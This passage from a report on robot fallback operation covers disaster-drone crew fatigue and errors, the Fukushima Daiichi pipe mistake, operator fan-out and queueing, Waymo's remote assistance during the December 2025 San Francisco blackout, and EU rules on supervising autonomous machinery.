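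The crew's lack of sleep plausibly caused the last two problems, but this is not certain. Murphy writes that it was the only change behind them. However, the altitude limit came from a flight on the US mainland, so the location had changed too, and Murphy accepts that the mapping problem could have been a software error. The team's longest stretch of work, more than 24 hours, began only on the day of the last problem.

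Hurricane Michael, in October 2018, was easier on the crews. They made 80 flights in four days on a predictable schedule, and they knew their drones well. Several squads still mislabelled their data. Two drones also nearly collided, because one squad had marked out an area that overlapped its neighbour's and both drones were flying there at the same height. The more experienced squad saw the other drone, changed altitude and abandoned its mission. Murphy could not tell whether the other squad had noticed.

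Researchers measured the fatigue of 16 experienced drone pilots at Hurricane Harvey, the Kilauea eruption and Hurricane Michael. After one day at Harvey, the pilots were as impaired as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, while the US legal limit for pilots of crewed aircraft is 0.04%. All 16 showed fatigue early, even with regular shifts and sleep, and never really recovered. They also made more errors when short of sleep, according to Texas Climate News' *Disaster drone pilots are working hard and getting tired research shows*.

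At Kilauea, the researchers used a three-minute alertness test and a wrist-worn heart rate sensor. Some pilots stopped taking the test, and all of them declined to rate their workload. If people skipped the test when they were busiest, the results may understate fatigue.

### Fifty-one errors at Hurricane Ian

The most detailed count of crew errors comes from Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in September 2022. Murphy, Manzini and Peres reviewed the logs of 34 drone missions from the first four days of flying and found 51 human errors (*Analysis of Human Errors in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Used During Hurricane Ian*, 2024). Three missions had no errors, 27 had errors that delayed or degraded the data, and four failed.

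The researchers separated errors in following procedures, such as naming files or checking pictures before leaving the site, from errors of skill in setting up or controlling the drone.

| Type of error | Autonomous flight | Manual flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Skill | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 26 | 25 | 51 |

Autonomous flight made little difference to the number of errors. Crews made 26 errors on the 20 missions that used it and 25 on the 17 that used manual flight (three missions used both). Skill errors were less common with autonomous flight, but all five errors that caused a mission to fail were skill errors, and three of them happened during autonomous flights.

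Crews made 35 of the 51 recorded errors after landing, 13 while preparing and three in flight. The logs included only errors that affected the data, so they would have left out flying mistakes such as narrowly missing a power line. The true number of errors was probably higher.

Lack of instruction does not explain the procedural errors well. Every squad had practised the data procedures within the past year, the task force leader went over them again at the start, and each mission came with a slip of paper showing the required format. Even so, 27 missions produced data in the wrong format. Data managers had to rename the files by hand in the evening, when the incident commander needed the files for planning.

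Skill errors fell from 0.83 per mission on the first day to 0.33 on the fourth, while procedural errors rose from 0.83 to 1.44. Murphy and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain the rise. It could also partly reflect new squads joining with their own habits, since police squads made none of the errors on the first two days but 16 of the 20 on the third.

### A fallback that nobody used

A bug in the mapping software caused three of the four failed missions. After take-off, it moved the camera so that the camera no longer pointed straight down. The drone flew the correct path and took pictures at the correct intervals, but the pictures were useless for a map. The squads could have flown the missions again with another available software package, but they did not, and with each failure they lost a day in an area that the incident commander badly wanted to see.

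The pilots did not recognise the fault during the flight, so they never chose between the two packages. They missed it even though their displays showed the camera's picture and it is easy to tell the ground from the horizon. Murphy and colleagues fear that the pilots assumed everything was working because the navigation was, which would be a form of automation complacency. A backup package is useful only if someone has the job of looking for the fault and knows when to switch.

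The failures happened on three successive days. Data managers could quickly see in the evening that the pictures were unusable, so a warning at the next morning's briefing might have saved the second and third missions.

In the fourth failed mission, a squad forgot to turn on the drone's recording. The squad should have caught this in the check after landing, while there was still a chance to fly again, but missed it again.

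### Attention in a nuclear exercise

Ground robot operators can run short of attention even in training. Robotics researchers who joined KHG's five-day exercise as trainees concluded that demands on the operator's attention were the main cause of degraded performance, according to *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response*. The cameras had narrow views and varying picture quality, and the operator had to work out what was around the robot while controlling its tracks, flippers and arm. As the trainees tired, they made many unnecessary movements.

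These observations fit Murphy's model, but they are not an independent test of it. The researchers used her categories to sort their own impressions, and only three trainees carried out the main mission. To avoid disrupting the exercise, the researchers relied on notes, videos and informal conversations.

KHG reduces the perceptual demands by sending a second, smaller robot behind the main one. The second robot has its own operator and shows the main robot from outside, so the driver can see whether the arm will clear a door frame.

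The organisation also starts with a warm-up. The trainees drove the main robot out of a crowded warehouse, used its arm to build a small slide from six wooden pieces and released a steel ball at the top. They found this difficult and stressful but thought it improved their coordination for the mission that followed.

### The wrong pipe at Fukushima Daiichi

A crew's mistake can stop a remote operation before the robot reaches its worksite. In August 2024, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the Fukushima Daiichi plant, made its first attempt to remove melted fuel from the plant's Unit 2 reactor. Workers were to push in a telescopic device with a gripper, using five pipes joined end to end. On 22 August, they noticed that the pipes were in the wrong order. According to ABC News' *A robot's attempt to get a sample of the melted nuclear fuel*, they could not fix this within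 their radiation time limit, so TEPCO stopped the work.

TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) traces the mistake to late July. Contract workers carried four of the five pipes towards the device, then left because they were nearing their planned radiation dose for the day. They reported that all five were in place. Their manager did not go to check, because of the radiation.

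The next day, workers threaded a cable through the four pipes. The manager noticed that one was missing, found it and mistook it for pipe 2 without reading its number. It was pipe 1, and the workers put it fourth on the manager's instructions. TEPCO staff confirmed that the cable was in but did not check the order.

Pipe 1 looked much like three of the others, and its number was hard to read through a full face mask. The operators in the remote control room couldn't see the numbers. The contractor had rehearsed the cable work in a mock-up, but always with the pipes in the right order. It considered carrying the pipes routine preparation and left it out of the training. The workers had therefore never practised the check that would have caught the mistake.

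TEPCO responded by adding markings to the pipes and checking the preparatory work itself. Work resumed after nearly three weeks, but then both cameras that showed the target area failed, and the crew had to pull the device all the way out to replace them (ABC News, *A robot retrieves the first melted fuel from Fukushima nuclear reactor*). In late October, the crew tried again while TEPCO staff watched in the remote operations room. The device gripped a fragment of less than 3 grams on 30 October, and workers sealed it in a container on 7 November (TEPCO, 2024). According to ABC News, the trip was originally planned to take two weeks, but it took 11.

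TEPCO fitted new cameras and made the gripper more stable for a second attempt in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO to begin second trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris*. The two attempts removed about 0.9 grams of the estimated 880 tons of fuel debris in the plant's three damaged reactors. In October 2026, the company put a robotic arm into Unit 2 to investigate further, and it expects to remove several more grams in 2027, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

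Another remote job at the same reactor has gone better. In June 2026, TEPCO began lifting spent fuel out of Unit 2's storage pool with remote-controlled cranes. Jiji Press' *Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly* (2026) reports that workers credit thorough preparation, including repeated practice with mock fuel assemblies of almost the same shape and weight as the real ones. The workers are judging their own work, and moving fuel assemblies from a pool is more predictable than picking up melted debris, but their practice is a good example of rehearsal that closely matches the job.

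### Driver, observer and specialist

Murphy cites experiments in which two responders using one robot to find a victim did nine times better than one responder alone. If this means that they were nine times as likely to find the victim, lone responders succeeded at most about 11% of the time, so the search must have been extremely hard for one person. A second person would help less in an easy search, but the result is still a strong reason not to send a robot into rubble with a single operator.

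In the smoke-filled warehouse, the driver would watch the gap between the racks and the position of the robot's tracks. An observer would watch the thermal image, map, battery and radio signal. A specialist, such as the warehouse manager or a structural engineer, would interpret the camera images, as a member of the crisis team did at the German chemical plant.

A squad also needs someone to look after the data. Two of the three squads at Kilauea had a data manager as well as a pilot and an observer. A data manager with each squad at Hurricane Ian might have noticed from the pictures that the camera was tilted while the squad was still on site and could fly again.

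These roles still matter when software is driving. The driver is the one who will have to take over, so they should be following the robot's route rather than doing other tasks such as renaming files. In a difficult search, one robot may need several people, although the usual hope is that one operator can look after several robots.

Extra people also make teamwork more demanding. Murphy recommends borrowing aviation's "sterile cockpit", which means no unnecessary conversation and no bystanders near the pilot. The specialist could speak to the observer, who would pass on what the driver needs to know, but anyone should be able to call "stop" directly.

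### Rest and shift limits

Airline pilots have regulated rest schedules, but the rules for drone pilots are less clear, according to Texas Climate News. A disaster service can set its own limits, which should count travel time. The crews responding to Hurricane Michael were about two hours' drive from the affected areas. A 12-hour working day with that drive at each end leaves eight hours for eating, charging batteries and sleeping.

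Shift limits also reduce how much a team can do. The three squads at Kilauea had eight positions in total. On eight-hour shifts, they could have kept one squad on duty around the clock, but not two. Murphy accepts that responders sometimes have to work day and night, and that getting people out safely may be worth losing a drone over a lava field. A commander who breaks a limit for this reason should also consider what else the drone could hit.

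Regular shifts did not prevent fatigue in the 16 pilots, so crews should plan for a tired operator even when they keep to shift limits. A robot that can wait in a safe state gives that operator time to think. A second person can confirm any command that removes a safeguard.

Fatigue is hard to measure by asking people how tired they are. *Fatigue in different groups of disaster responders after the 2024 Noto Peninsula Earthquake* used more than 23,000 daily health reports from over 7,000 responders in Japan, about three per person, but many responders did not report every day. The researchers also could not tell whether poor sleep came before or after the fatigue.

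Murphy and colleagues suggest tracking errors in the mission logs instead, which requires nothing extra from the crew. But the counts for one squad are small. Squads at Hurricane Ian averaged 1.5 errors per mission. If errors occurred at random at that rate, a squad flying one mission a day would make three or more on about one day in five, even if it weren't unusually tired. One bad day is therefore a reason to talk to the squad, but resting it would be better justified after several in a row.

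Switching on more automation when the crew is exhausted may not help. Murphy warns that tired people may not trust the change and supervising the software may overtax them further. She argues that these functions should be part of normal operations, so that the crew already knows them.

### Warm-ups, software updates and drills

A warm-up area is a safe place near the site where operators can refresh their skills before the mission. At Kilauea, the pilot could have used one to practice for a few minutes with the unfamiliar drone and its new camera before flying near the power lines. There may not be time or space for a warm-up area, so a service should also record when each operator last used each robot.

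Crews should not install new software during a deployment unless the mission depends on it. During Hurricane Harvey, a drone manufacturer released a mandatory update that introduced a dangerous bug. A purchase contract could let the service postpone updates until it has tested them. Murphy makes an exception for equipment that a mission needs, such as the gas sensors at Kilauea, which the team first flew in benign conditions.

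Drills should include robot failures and mistakes in preparing the robot. To rehearse the fault from Hurricane Ian, a trainer could tilt the camera after take-off without telling the crew. The crew would pass only if it noticed the tilt, switched to the other software and produced a usable map. For the fault at Fukushima Daiichi, the trainer would hand over the pipes in the wrong order. As with planted errors in recorded missions, some runs should have no fault.

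Practice improves remote handling. In *How Surgeons Master Robots*, Nandi (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a surgical robot to guide a ring along a rail. When tested again after training, they were faster and had fewer collisions and drops than in their first training session. However, the rail stayed the same between attempts, unlike a damaged building, which changes constantly.

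Using a robot often in ordinary work is not enough either. At Hurricane Ian, eight fire and police squads made 44 errors (5.5 per squad), while two squads from a university and an insurance company made seven (3.5 per squad). The squads may have flown different numbers of missions. Murphy and colleagues think agencies that fly often may fall back on their own procedures when they work for someone else. They recommend more training between agencies, and software that helps crews set up a mission and check the data.

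### Who will still have the field skill

A fallback operator needs to understand the hazards at the scene as well as the controls. Someone who has fought fires knows how smoke moves before a room ignites, or when a sagging roof is about to fall. Bainbridge worried that later generations of plant operators would lack the skills of earlier ones, and the same concern applies to this knowledge.

Suppose a firefighter enters 30 burning buildings a year and needs 150 entries to learn to judge them well. That takes five years, or 15 if robots take over two-thirds of the entries. These numbers are invented, but the real loss of experience could be worse, because a fire service will send robots to the most dangerous fires first. Operators would then have the least experience of the places where robots are most likely to need help.

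TEPCO's response to the pipe mistake shows that remote work can depend on people with hands-on experience. The original plan had not taken enough account of what workers in heavy protective clothing could see and do, so the company recruited people who had done difficult field jobs to go through the whole procedure again.

Such people will be harder to find later. Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that the Japanese government and TEPCO plan to use AI-controlled robots at the Fukushima plant, and that large-scale removal of melted fuel from Unit 3 is due in the 2037 financial year. A worker who was 35 at the time of the accident will be about 61 by then.

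This loss of experience is avoidable, and most fire services are not close to facing it. Robots still attend few fires, and many go where no firefighter could have gone, so they don't take experience away from crews. For now, the more common problem is too little practice with the robot.

KHG's arrangement helps with both kinds of skill. It keeps a team on call around the clock and trains about 140 more people from service companies. It also takes on low-risk routine work, such as simple radiation measurements. A fire service could similarly use its robots at small fires and rotate their operators through ordinary crews, so that the person at the controls has recently been inside a burning building.

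A firefighter who goes in partly to maintain these skills faces a risk that sending a robot could have avoided. Training fires in purpose-built structures are safer, but crews can practise only what the trainers thought to include, as with the mock-up at Fukushima Daiichi.

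## How many robots one operator can back up

A person who steers a robot throughout a mission has no time for a second one. When software does most of the driving, the same person may be able to back up several. Fan-out is the researchers' term for the number of robots one person can operate or back up at once.

Fan-out depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably while nobody attends to it, and interaction time is how long one intervention takes. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula that amounts to:

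fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot searches a warehouse for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one operator can back up six such robots, because the other five keep working while the operator helps one. In a crisis, thicker smoke might stop each robot after 3 minutes, and freeing it might take 4. The fan-out, the number of robots one operator can back up, is then 1.75, so the operator can't keep even two robots working.

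### What the formula assumes

The formula gives an upper limit. Six robots that each need 2 minutes of help in every 12 take up all the operator's time, and they avoid waiting only if they call in perfect rotation. If the 2 minutes of help and the 10 minutes before the next call vary at random around those averages, the standard queueing model predicts that about four of the six robots will be working at any moment and that a robot that calls will wait nearly 3 minutes on average for the operator.

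Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, working out that robot's situation, solving the problem and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots in more varied places. An operator who turns from a robot in an aisle to one on a staircase has to work out the second robot's situation from the beginning.

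Neglect time can also be misleading, since a long one is useful only if the robot gets something done in it. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also covers less ground.

Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume, in their work on robot teams, that the robots are alike, far from the operator and busy with separate tasks. But rescue robots often depend on each other, for example when one carries the radio relay for the rest. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) add that the usual model ignores false alarms, which take up the operator's time without helping any robot.

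### Experiments with several robots

Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula in 2004 with simulated search races. Eight people at a time competed for prize money, each using 18 robots to find 10 targets in an unexplored maze. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of each person's robots were moving, and they took the average as the fan-out.

| Simulated robot | Cluttered maze | Less cluttered maze | Cluttered maze, smaller screen |
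|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Better software raised the fan-out, as the formula predicts, and so did easier surroundings. Increasing the share of the maze covered by obstacles from 22% to 35% was enough to nearly halve the number of planning robots that one person could keep moving. A fire service that measures fan-out in a tidy training building will therefore probably overestimate it. When the bouncing robots went five times as fast, their fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, because they reached the next obstacle sooner.

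The researchers could not measure interaction time directly because much of it is spent thinking. They calculated it from the other two quantities and checked whether it stayed the same for all robots with the same controls. It did in the first two races, but on the smaller screen the simplest robot took noticeably more effort than the others. The formula is therefore a reasonable approximation, but it becomes unreliable when fan-out is close to one, as is likely in a crisis. Another limitation is that the simulated robots never crashed or broke down.

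In an urban search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle) of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. The planning robot therefore took up about 43% of its operator's time, and the other about 60%. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots. A manufacturer's fan-out figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which robots, surroundings and tasks it came from.

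Robots may have to wait for help even when their operator's average workload is low. Based on tests of one robot arm, *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that helping ten such arms would take 8.5% to 30.8% of an operator's time, depending on the task. But according to the paper, these averages put no upper limit on how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait.

### How a queue builds up

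In a larger team, any free operator can help the next robot that needs it. The table uses an illustrative fleet of 40 robots and five operators, where each intervention takes 2 minutes on average. It compares a calm day, when each robot works for 30 minutes before it needs help, with a bad day, when each works for 5 minutes.

| | Help needed after 30 minutes | Help needed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
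| Robots working | 37.4 | 12.5 |
| Robots getting help | 2.5 | 5 |
| Robots waiting | 0.1 | 22.5 |
| Average wait | About 5 seconds | About 9 minutes |

On the bad day, five operators working at top speed each finish an intervention every 2 minutes, so together they release 2.5 robots a minute. Each released robot works for 5 minutes, so 12.5 are working at any time. Five more are getting help, and the remaining 22.5 of the 40 robots are in the queue. The queue moves at 2.5 robots a minute, so each robot waits 9 minutes.

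On the calm day, the five operators are busy half the time and may seem to have plenty of spare capacity. If the robots need help six times as often, there is enough work to keep more than 11 operators busy, and the average wait grows more than a hundredfold. The operators still finish each case as quickly as before, so a manager who tracked only that speed would not notice the problem.

### Why requests arrive together

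The calculation assumes that each robot runs into problems independently of the others. In a disaster, one event can affect many robots at once. Smoke may block every camera on a floor, and an aftershock may make every robot's map wrong.

If all 40 robots call at the same moment, the operators can answer five every 2 minutes. The average robot waits 7 minutes and the last five wait 14. If this happens once a day and the robots need no other help, the five operators spend about 1% of the day helping them, so five could seem like too many.

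Pooling operators works well when robots request help independently, because a surge from some usually coincides with a lull from others. It can't even out a surge from all of them at once. If 40 calls arrive simultaneously, a service needs 20 operators to answer them all within 2 minutes, and for 80 calls it needs 40.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, modelled how many operators a centre needs to support driverless cars. In their model, the number of operators has to grow in proportion to the size of the batches in which requests arrive. They focused mainly on batches from a single car, which would send many simulated versions of its next few seconds to different people, but they note that disasters also produce large batches. They still found remote support much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car.

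### The San Francisco blackout

The largest public test of remote human backup in a city emergency took place in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car sends a specific question to a remote assistant, and the car's software can use or reject the answer. The assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. At a dark traffic light, the software normally treats the junction as a four-way stop and drives on when the car's turn comes. Sometimes it first requests confirmation from an assistant that this is safe, and the car waits for the answer.

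This worked for about five hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic lights were out from noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 3 pm the company began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number and answers slowed. Cars waiting at dark junctions added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and reopened most of it the next day.

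Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this confuses stops with cars. The 1,593 stops include some with causes other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

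The rest had more serious consequences. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand, according to SFCTA. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency management department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to report the problem, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company's executives directly. The department's director said that city crews had become a default roadside assistance service, which could delay help for people in real danger.

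### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo blamed a spike in confirmation requests. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, and that it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. The confirmations had worked in smaller outages. A rule that produces a manageable number of requests from a small fleet can therefore overwhelm the people answering them when the fleet grows, even if each request is sensible.

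In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the blackout had sent a request at once, and each took a minute to answer, 70 assistants would have needed about 12 minutes to answer them all. The requests were actually spread out, but each car could send another at the next junction where the traffic lights were out, and the assistants also covered other cities.

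At a hearing in March, a city supervisor criticised Waymo for relying on assistants in the Philippines. Distance probably mattered little, because the cars stood still for minutes, while Waymo says the typical one-way delay is 0.25 seconds for assistants abroad and 0.15 seconds for those in the United States.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble, and that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. Waymo's programme manager told the hearing that the company had not stopped immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

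In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that the queue was badly managed. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately could respond to a car at the back while the cars ahead still block it. Smith also argues that a car has not reached a safe state if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

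Smith was speculating a few days after the event, but Waymo's later account fits the idea that requests exceeded the capacity to answer them. It is harder to tell how much of the problem was due to a shortage of assistants and how much to the order in which they worked. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had earlier withheld the number of stops as a trade secret. Waymo published that number three weeks later.

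Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark junctions without asking anyone. The company told the hearing it had further trained its hotline staff and created a form of triage for urgent problems.

### Later disruptions in 2026

These changes addressed one cause of a surge, but others followed. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked the road. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that some drivers were stuck for over three hours and that crews had to tow cars with dead batteries. Remote assistants could not fix dead batteries, so a fleet also needs enough people and tow trucks on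 the ground.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. This time Waymo followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at around 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). One car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. Withdrawing early probably limited the number of stranded cars, although a flood and a blackout are too different for a fair comparison.

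In the same month, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because they had trouble with closed motorway lanes and with junctions where a person was directing traffic (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). During the December blackout, police had directed traffic at some of the dark junctions. An instruction to treat every dark light as a four-way stop would be wrong there, so the cars still need to recognise when police are directing traffic.

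### How robotaxis differ from rescue robots

The blackout is good evidence that one event can overwhelm a remote support team that copes well on ordinary days. Its numbers don't apply to disaster robots, because robotaxis drive on mapped streets and mostly need short answers, while a rescue robot in rubble may need someone to steer it for several minutes. One operator can therefore back up far fewer rescue robots than robotaxis.

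A fire service has only a few robots, so few will need an operator at once, but the wait can still be long. If three robots get stuck at the same time and one operator needs 10 minutes to free each, the last one waits 20 minutes, possibly beside a fire. The robots may also share a radio link with their operators and be unable to request help if it fails, whereas Waymo's cars could still send requests.

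The largest difference is that a taxi company can take its cars off the road when conditions get bad, losing some fares, whereas a rescue service sends its robots out because conditions are bad.

### Making the wait harmless

The most useful remedy is for a robot to move out of the way before it signals for help, for example by pulling over to the kerb or backing off a staircase. The queue is no shorter, but it then matters much less whether the operator responds in 10 seconds or 10 minutes. This also works when the radio fails.

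A car in the middle of a full junction may have nowhere to go. A robot therefore has to wait for the operator's answer before it enters a junction or staircase, while it still has room to move. Waymo's cars often stopped before the junction, but in a traffic lane, where cars behind them could not easily get past.

### Shortening the queue

One answer can serve many robots if they have the same problem. If 40 robots each request a decision on whether to use their maps after a power cut, an operator might decide once for all of them, in 2 minutes instead of 80. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* says that a single command to a military swarm reduces the interaction time for each robot and so raises the fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage. Waymo's regional outage message also applies one decision to many vehicles.

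A mistake in an instruction sent to a whole fleet reaches every robot. Before telling the fleet to drive through thin smoke, an operator should test the instruction on one robot, limit it to one floor and set it to expire after a few minutes. Robots whose sensors show something different, such as a heat source behind the smoke, should still ask the operator.

Triage changes the order in which operators answer requests. If five of the 40 robots are blocking an escape route and the operators answer those first, the five get help immediately instead of waiting an average of 7 minutes, as they would in random order. Triage can also shorten the average wait for all the robots. If half the requests take 1 minute and half take 3, answering the short ones first cuts the average wait from 7 minutes to 5, but answering the long ones first raises it to 9.

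To rank requests, the software needs data on what each robot is blocking, how hot it is getting and whether another robot is in its way. In a long emergency, new urgent requests keep arriving, so some robots may never reach the front of the queue. Someone has to watch for these robots, and a robot's priority should rise as it waits.

Using reserve staff to go from five operators to 20 cuts the average wait for 40 simultaneous requests from 7 minutes to 1. But the reserve staff must be trained, recently practised and able to start within minutes. In San Francisco, the lights began to fail about five hours before the backlog, which would have been enough time to call people in, but an earthquake would give no such warning. Reserve staff should also work somewhere that the same disaster won't cut off.

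Withdrawing part of the fleet reduces the number of working robots by less than you might expect. On the bad day in the earlier table, only 12.5 of the 40 robots are working on average. If the service parks 22 of them safely and runs the other 18, about 11 will be working, and the average wait will drop from 9 minutes to just under 1. The 22 extra robots mostly add to the queue. A fire service with more robots than its operators can handle should likewise keep some outside, ready to replace any that fail.

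A service has to decide early whether to withdraw robots, because they need time and a clear route to leave. Some withdrawals will therefore prove needless. These are easier to accept if the service has agreed on a trigger beforehand, such as an average wait of more than one minute, than if a manager has to justify each one afterwards.

### Sharing repairs between local and remote people

Some requests for help require someone on site. At the San Francisco hearing, supervisors discussed whether Waymo could pay workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars. A person nearby can close a door, pull a robot off a ledge or change a battery, but usually has another job to do.

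Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested a program that decides whether a robot should ask a local or a remote person. It describes each failure by the physical effort, thought and urgency involved, and keeps an estimate of how well each person copes with each. For every failure, it gives each person a score:

score = fit between person and failure × (past speed, weighted by urgency − share of the repair time so far)

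The person with the higher score gets the job. The last term stops the program from always choosing the same person. After each repair, the program checks whether the person finished within a time limit and adjusts its estimates. The limit is shorter for urgent failures.

Twenty people took part in pairs, one near the robot and the other at a screen. Both solved Sudoku puzzles while the robot collected medicines from shelves. The robot had occasional planned failures, such as missing its grip or meeting an object that was too large for its gripper and that only the local person could move. The table compares the program with random assignment.

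| Measure | Random assignment | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed in time | 69% | 85% |
| Failures fixed in time by the remote person | 40.5% | 55% |
| Total time with a failure | 313 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Time to finish the task | 633 seconds | 572 seconds |
| Difference in repair time between the two people | 132 seconds | 34 seconds |

Participants solved puzzles at the same rate in both conditions, so the faster repairs did not slow their other work. The improvement is real, but random assignment is easy to beat because it can send a job that requires lifting a box to a person at a screen. Local people fixed almost every failure in time under both methods. Sending them every job might therefore have achieved a higher success rate than the program, but it would have interrupted them constantly.

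That alternative is much less attractive at a disaster, where the robot is used to keep people out of danger. The program penalizes the use of a local person's time but has no term for danger. An emergency service adapting it would need to add a danger penalty large enough that the software never sends a firefighter into a burning aisle to free a camera. Genua and colleagues also assume that every failure belongs to a known type and that fatigue doesn't change what people can do.

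The program also needs practice data. In one simulated run, its estimates settled only after about 20 failures, and the participants spent 20 minutes fixing failures before the real test. A fire crew could collect this data in drills, but a few simple rules may work just as well for a small team. The incident commander could list beforehand which jobs always go to the remote operator, which a firefighter may do from a safe place, and which robots the crew will abandon if they get stuck.

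## Legal duties and responsibility for the outcome

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law specifically on the remote takeover of disaster robots. The duties come from laws on machinery, artificial intelligence, aircraft and driverless cars. Which law applies depends on the type of robot and who uses it, so two robots at the same fire can fall under different rules.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation lets a supervisor do

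*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, comes closest to describing a fallback operator. It sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet to sell a machine in the European Union. It will apply from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy.

The regulation has rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines with a mode in which they operate safely without constant input from an operator. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and alerts and give limited orders. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must be unable to operate while the function is inactive.

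The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. In the smoke-filled warehouse, a supervisor could back the robot away from a burning rack, but could not switch off its obstacle detection or steer it through the hanging plastic sheet to continue the search.

To do those things, the supervisor would have to become a driver, a term that in the regulation includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. The robot would therefore need a separate mode for manual driving. The selected mode must override every other mode except the emergency stop, and when a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, apart from their stop controls. If a mode disables a protective device, hazardous movements must continue only while the driver holds the control. These rules suit an explicit handover and a limited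 override.

Other parts of the text suit a factory or a quarry better than a fire. The supervisor must have a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and position, which is rarely possible in smoke. The supervisory function may accept orders only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this rule would block even a remote stop when the video freezes, although a separate rule requires the emergency stop to work in every mode.

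The regulation also requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. A robot that stops beside a burning rack could be destroyed, but the regulation mainly protects people, so losing a robot in an empty building matters little under it. Stopping on a staircase that people are using to escape, however, could create a danger. The regulation also requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation, so the manufacturer would have to reconcile the two requirements.

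These duties fall on the manufacturer, but a fire service that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The regulation does not cover most aircraft and boats, or machines specially designed for the police or the military. It also excludes machines for nuclear installations if complying could undermine nuclear safety. It has no general exclusion for fire and rescue services.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

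*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to override its output and bring it to a safe stop with a stop button or similar procedure.

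Article 14 requires the system to enable its overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. The problem is real, but awareness is a weak remedy. In an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, warning people worked less well than letting them see the automation fail.

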